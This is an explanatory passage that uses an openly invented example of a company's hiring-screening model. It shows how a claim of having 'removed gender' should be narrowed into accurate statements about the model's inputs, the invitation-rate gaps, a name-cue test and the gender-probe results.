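In this invented example, a company tells customers, "We removed gender from our screening model." It deleted the name and gender fields from the input, retrained the model and applied linear erasure to the output of the model's last layer. It then tested the old and new versions on 10,000 men and 10,000 women who had applied for customer-service jobs in 2025 and whose records were not in the training data. The company left out another 3,000 applicants who described their gender in another way or did not answer.

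| Test | Version 1 | Version 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Men invited to interview | 30% | 29% |
| Women invited to interview | 24% | 27% |
| Gap in invitation rates | 6 points | 2 points (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Advantage from changing "women's" to "men's" in the name of a sports team | not tested | 0.3 points (−0.1 to 0.7) |
| Linear probe's accuracy for gender | 71% | 50.6% (49.6% to 51.6%) |
| Neural-network probe's accuracy for gender | 78% | 57.0% (56.0% to 58.0%) |

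For the sports-team test, the company used 6,000 CVs, each in two versions, and set a margin of 1 point beforehand. It trained the probes on half of the applicants and tested them on the other half, with equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The original sentence is false if it is taken to include the model's internal representation, because the neural network identifies gender more often than chance. The company could replace that sentence with five others.

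A company could write, "Version 2 of our screening model does not receive the name or gender field from the application form, but it does receive the rest of the CV, which can reveal gender." The company can support this with a list of the model's inputs. Without the second half of the sentence, readers might assume that the model has no remaining clues about gender.

"Among 20,000 men and women who applied for customer-service jobs in 2025, the gap between men's and women's invitation rates was 2 percentage points, compared with 6 points for Version 1." To support this comparison, the company needs an interval for the reduction itself. After the switch to Version 2, 400 men lost an invitation and 300 gained one, while 250 women lost one and 550 gained one. These counts give an interval of 3.2 to 4.8 points for the 4-point reduction, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The company doesn't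 call the new model fair because it has no data on which applicants would have done the job well. Its claim also doesn't cover the 3,000 people left out.

The company can say, "Changing 'women's' to 'men's' in the name of a sports team changed the invitation rate by less than 1 percentage point, the limit we set before testing," because the whole interval is within that limit. This claim covers only that cue. Saying "Gender has no effect on our model's decisions" would go too far, since the company did not test other cues and a 2-point gap remains between real women and men.

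The company could write, "A neural network could still predict applicants' gender from the model's internal data 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing." Reporting only the linear probe, which did no better than chance, would be accurate but would mislead a reader who didn't know that a stronger probe had succeeded. If the company mentions the linear result, it should give the neural network's result beside it.

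"We will repeat these tests whenever we retrain the model, change its inputs or use it for another kind of job, and at least once a year." This sentence is a promise, so no test result supports it. The company should publish the later results, including any that are worse, to let customers check whether it has kept the promise.

Five sentences are too many for an advertisement, so the company could use a short version that links to the full statement: "In our test on 2025 applicants for customer-service jobs, the gap between men's and women's invitation rates fell from 6 percentage points to 2."
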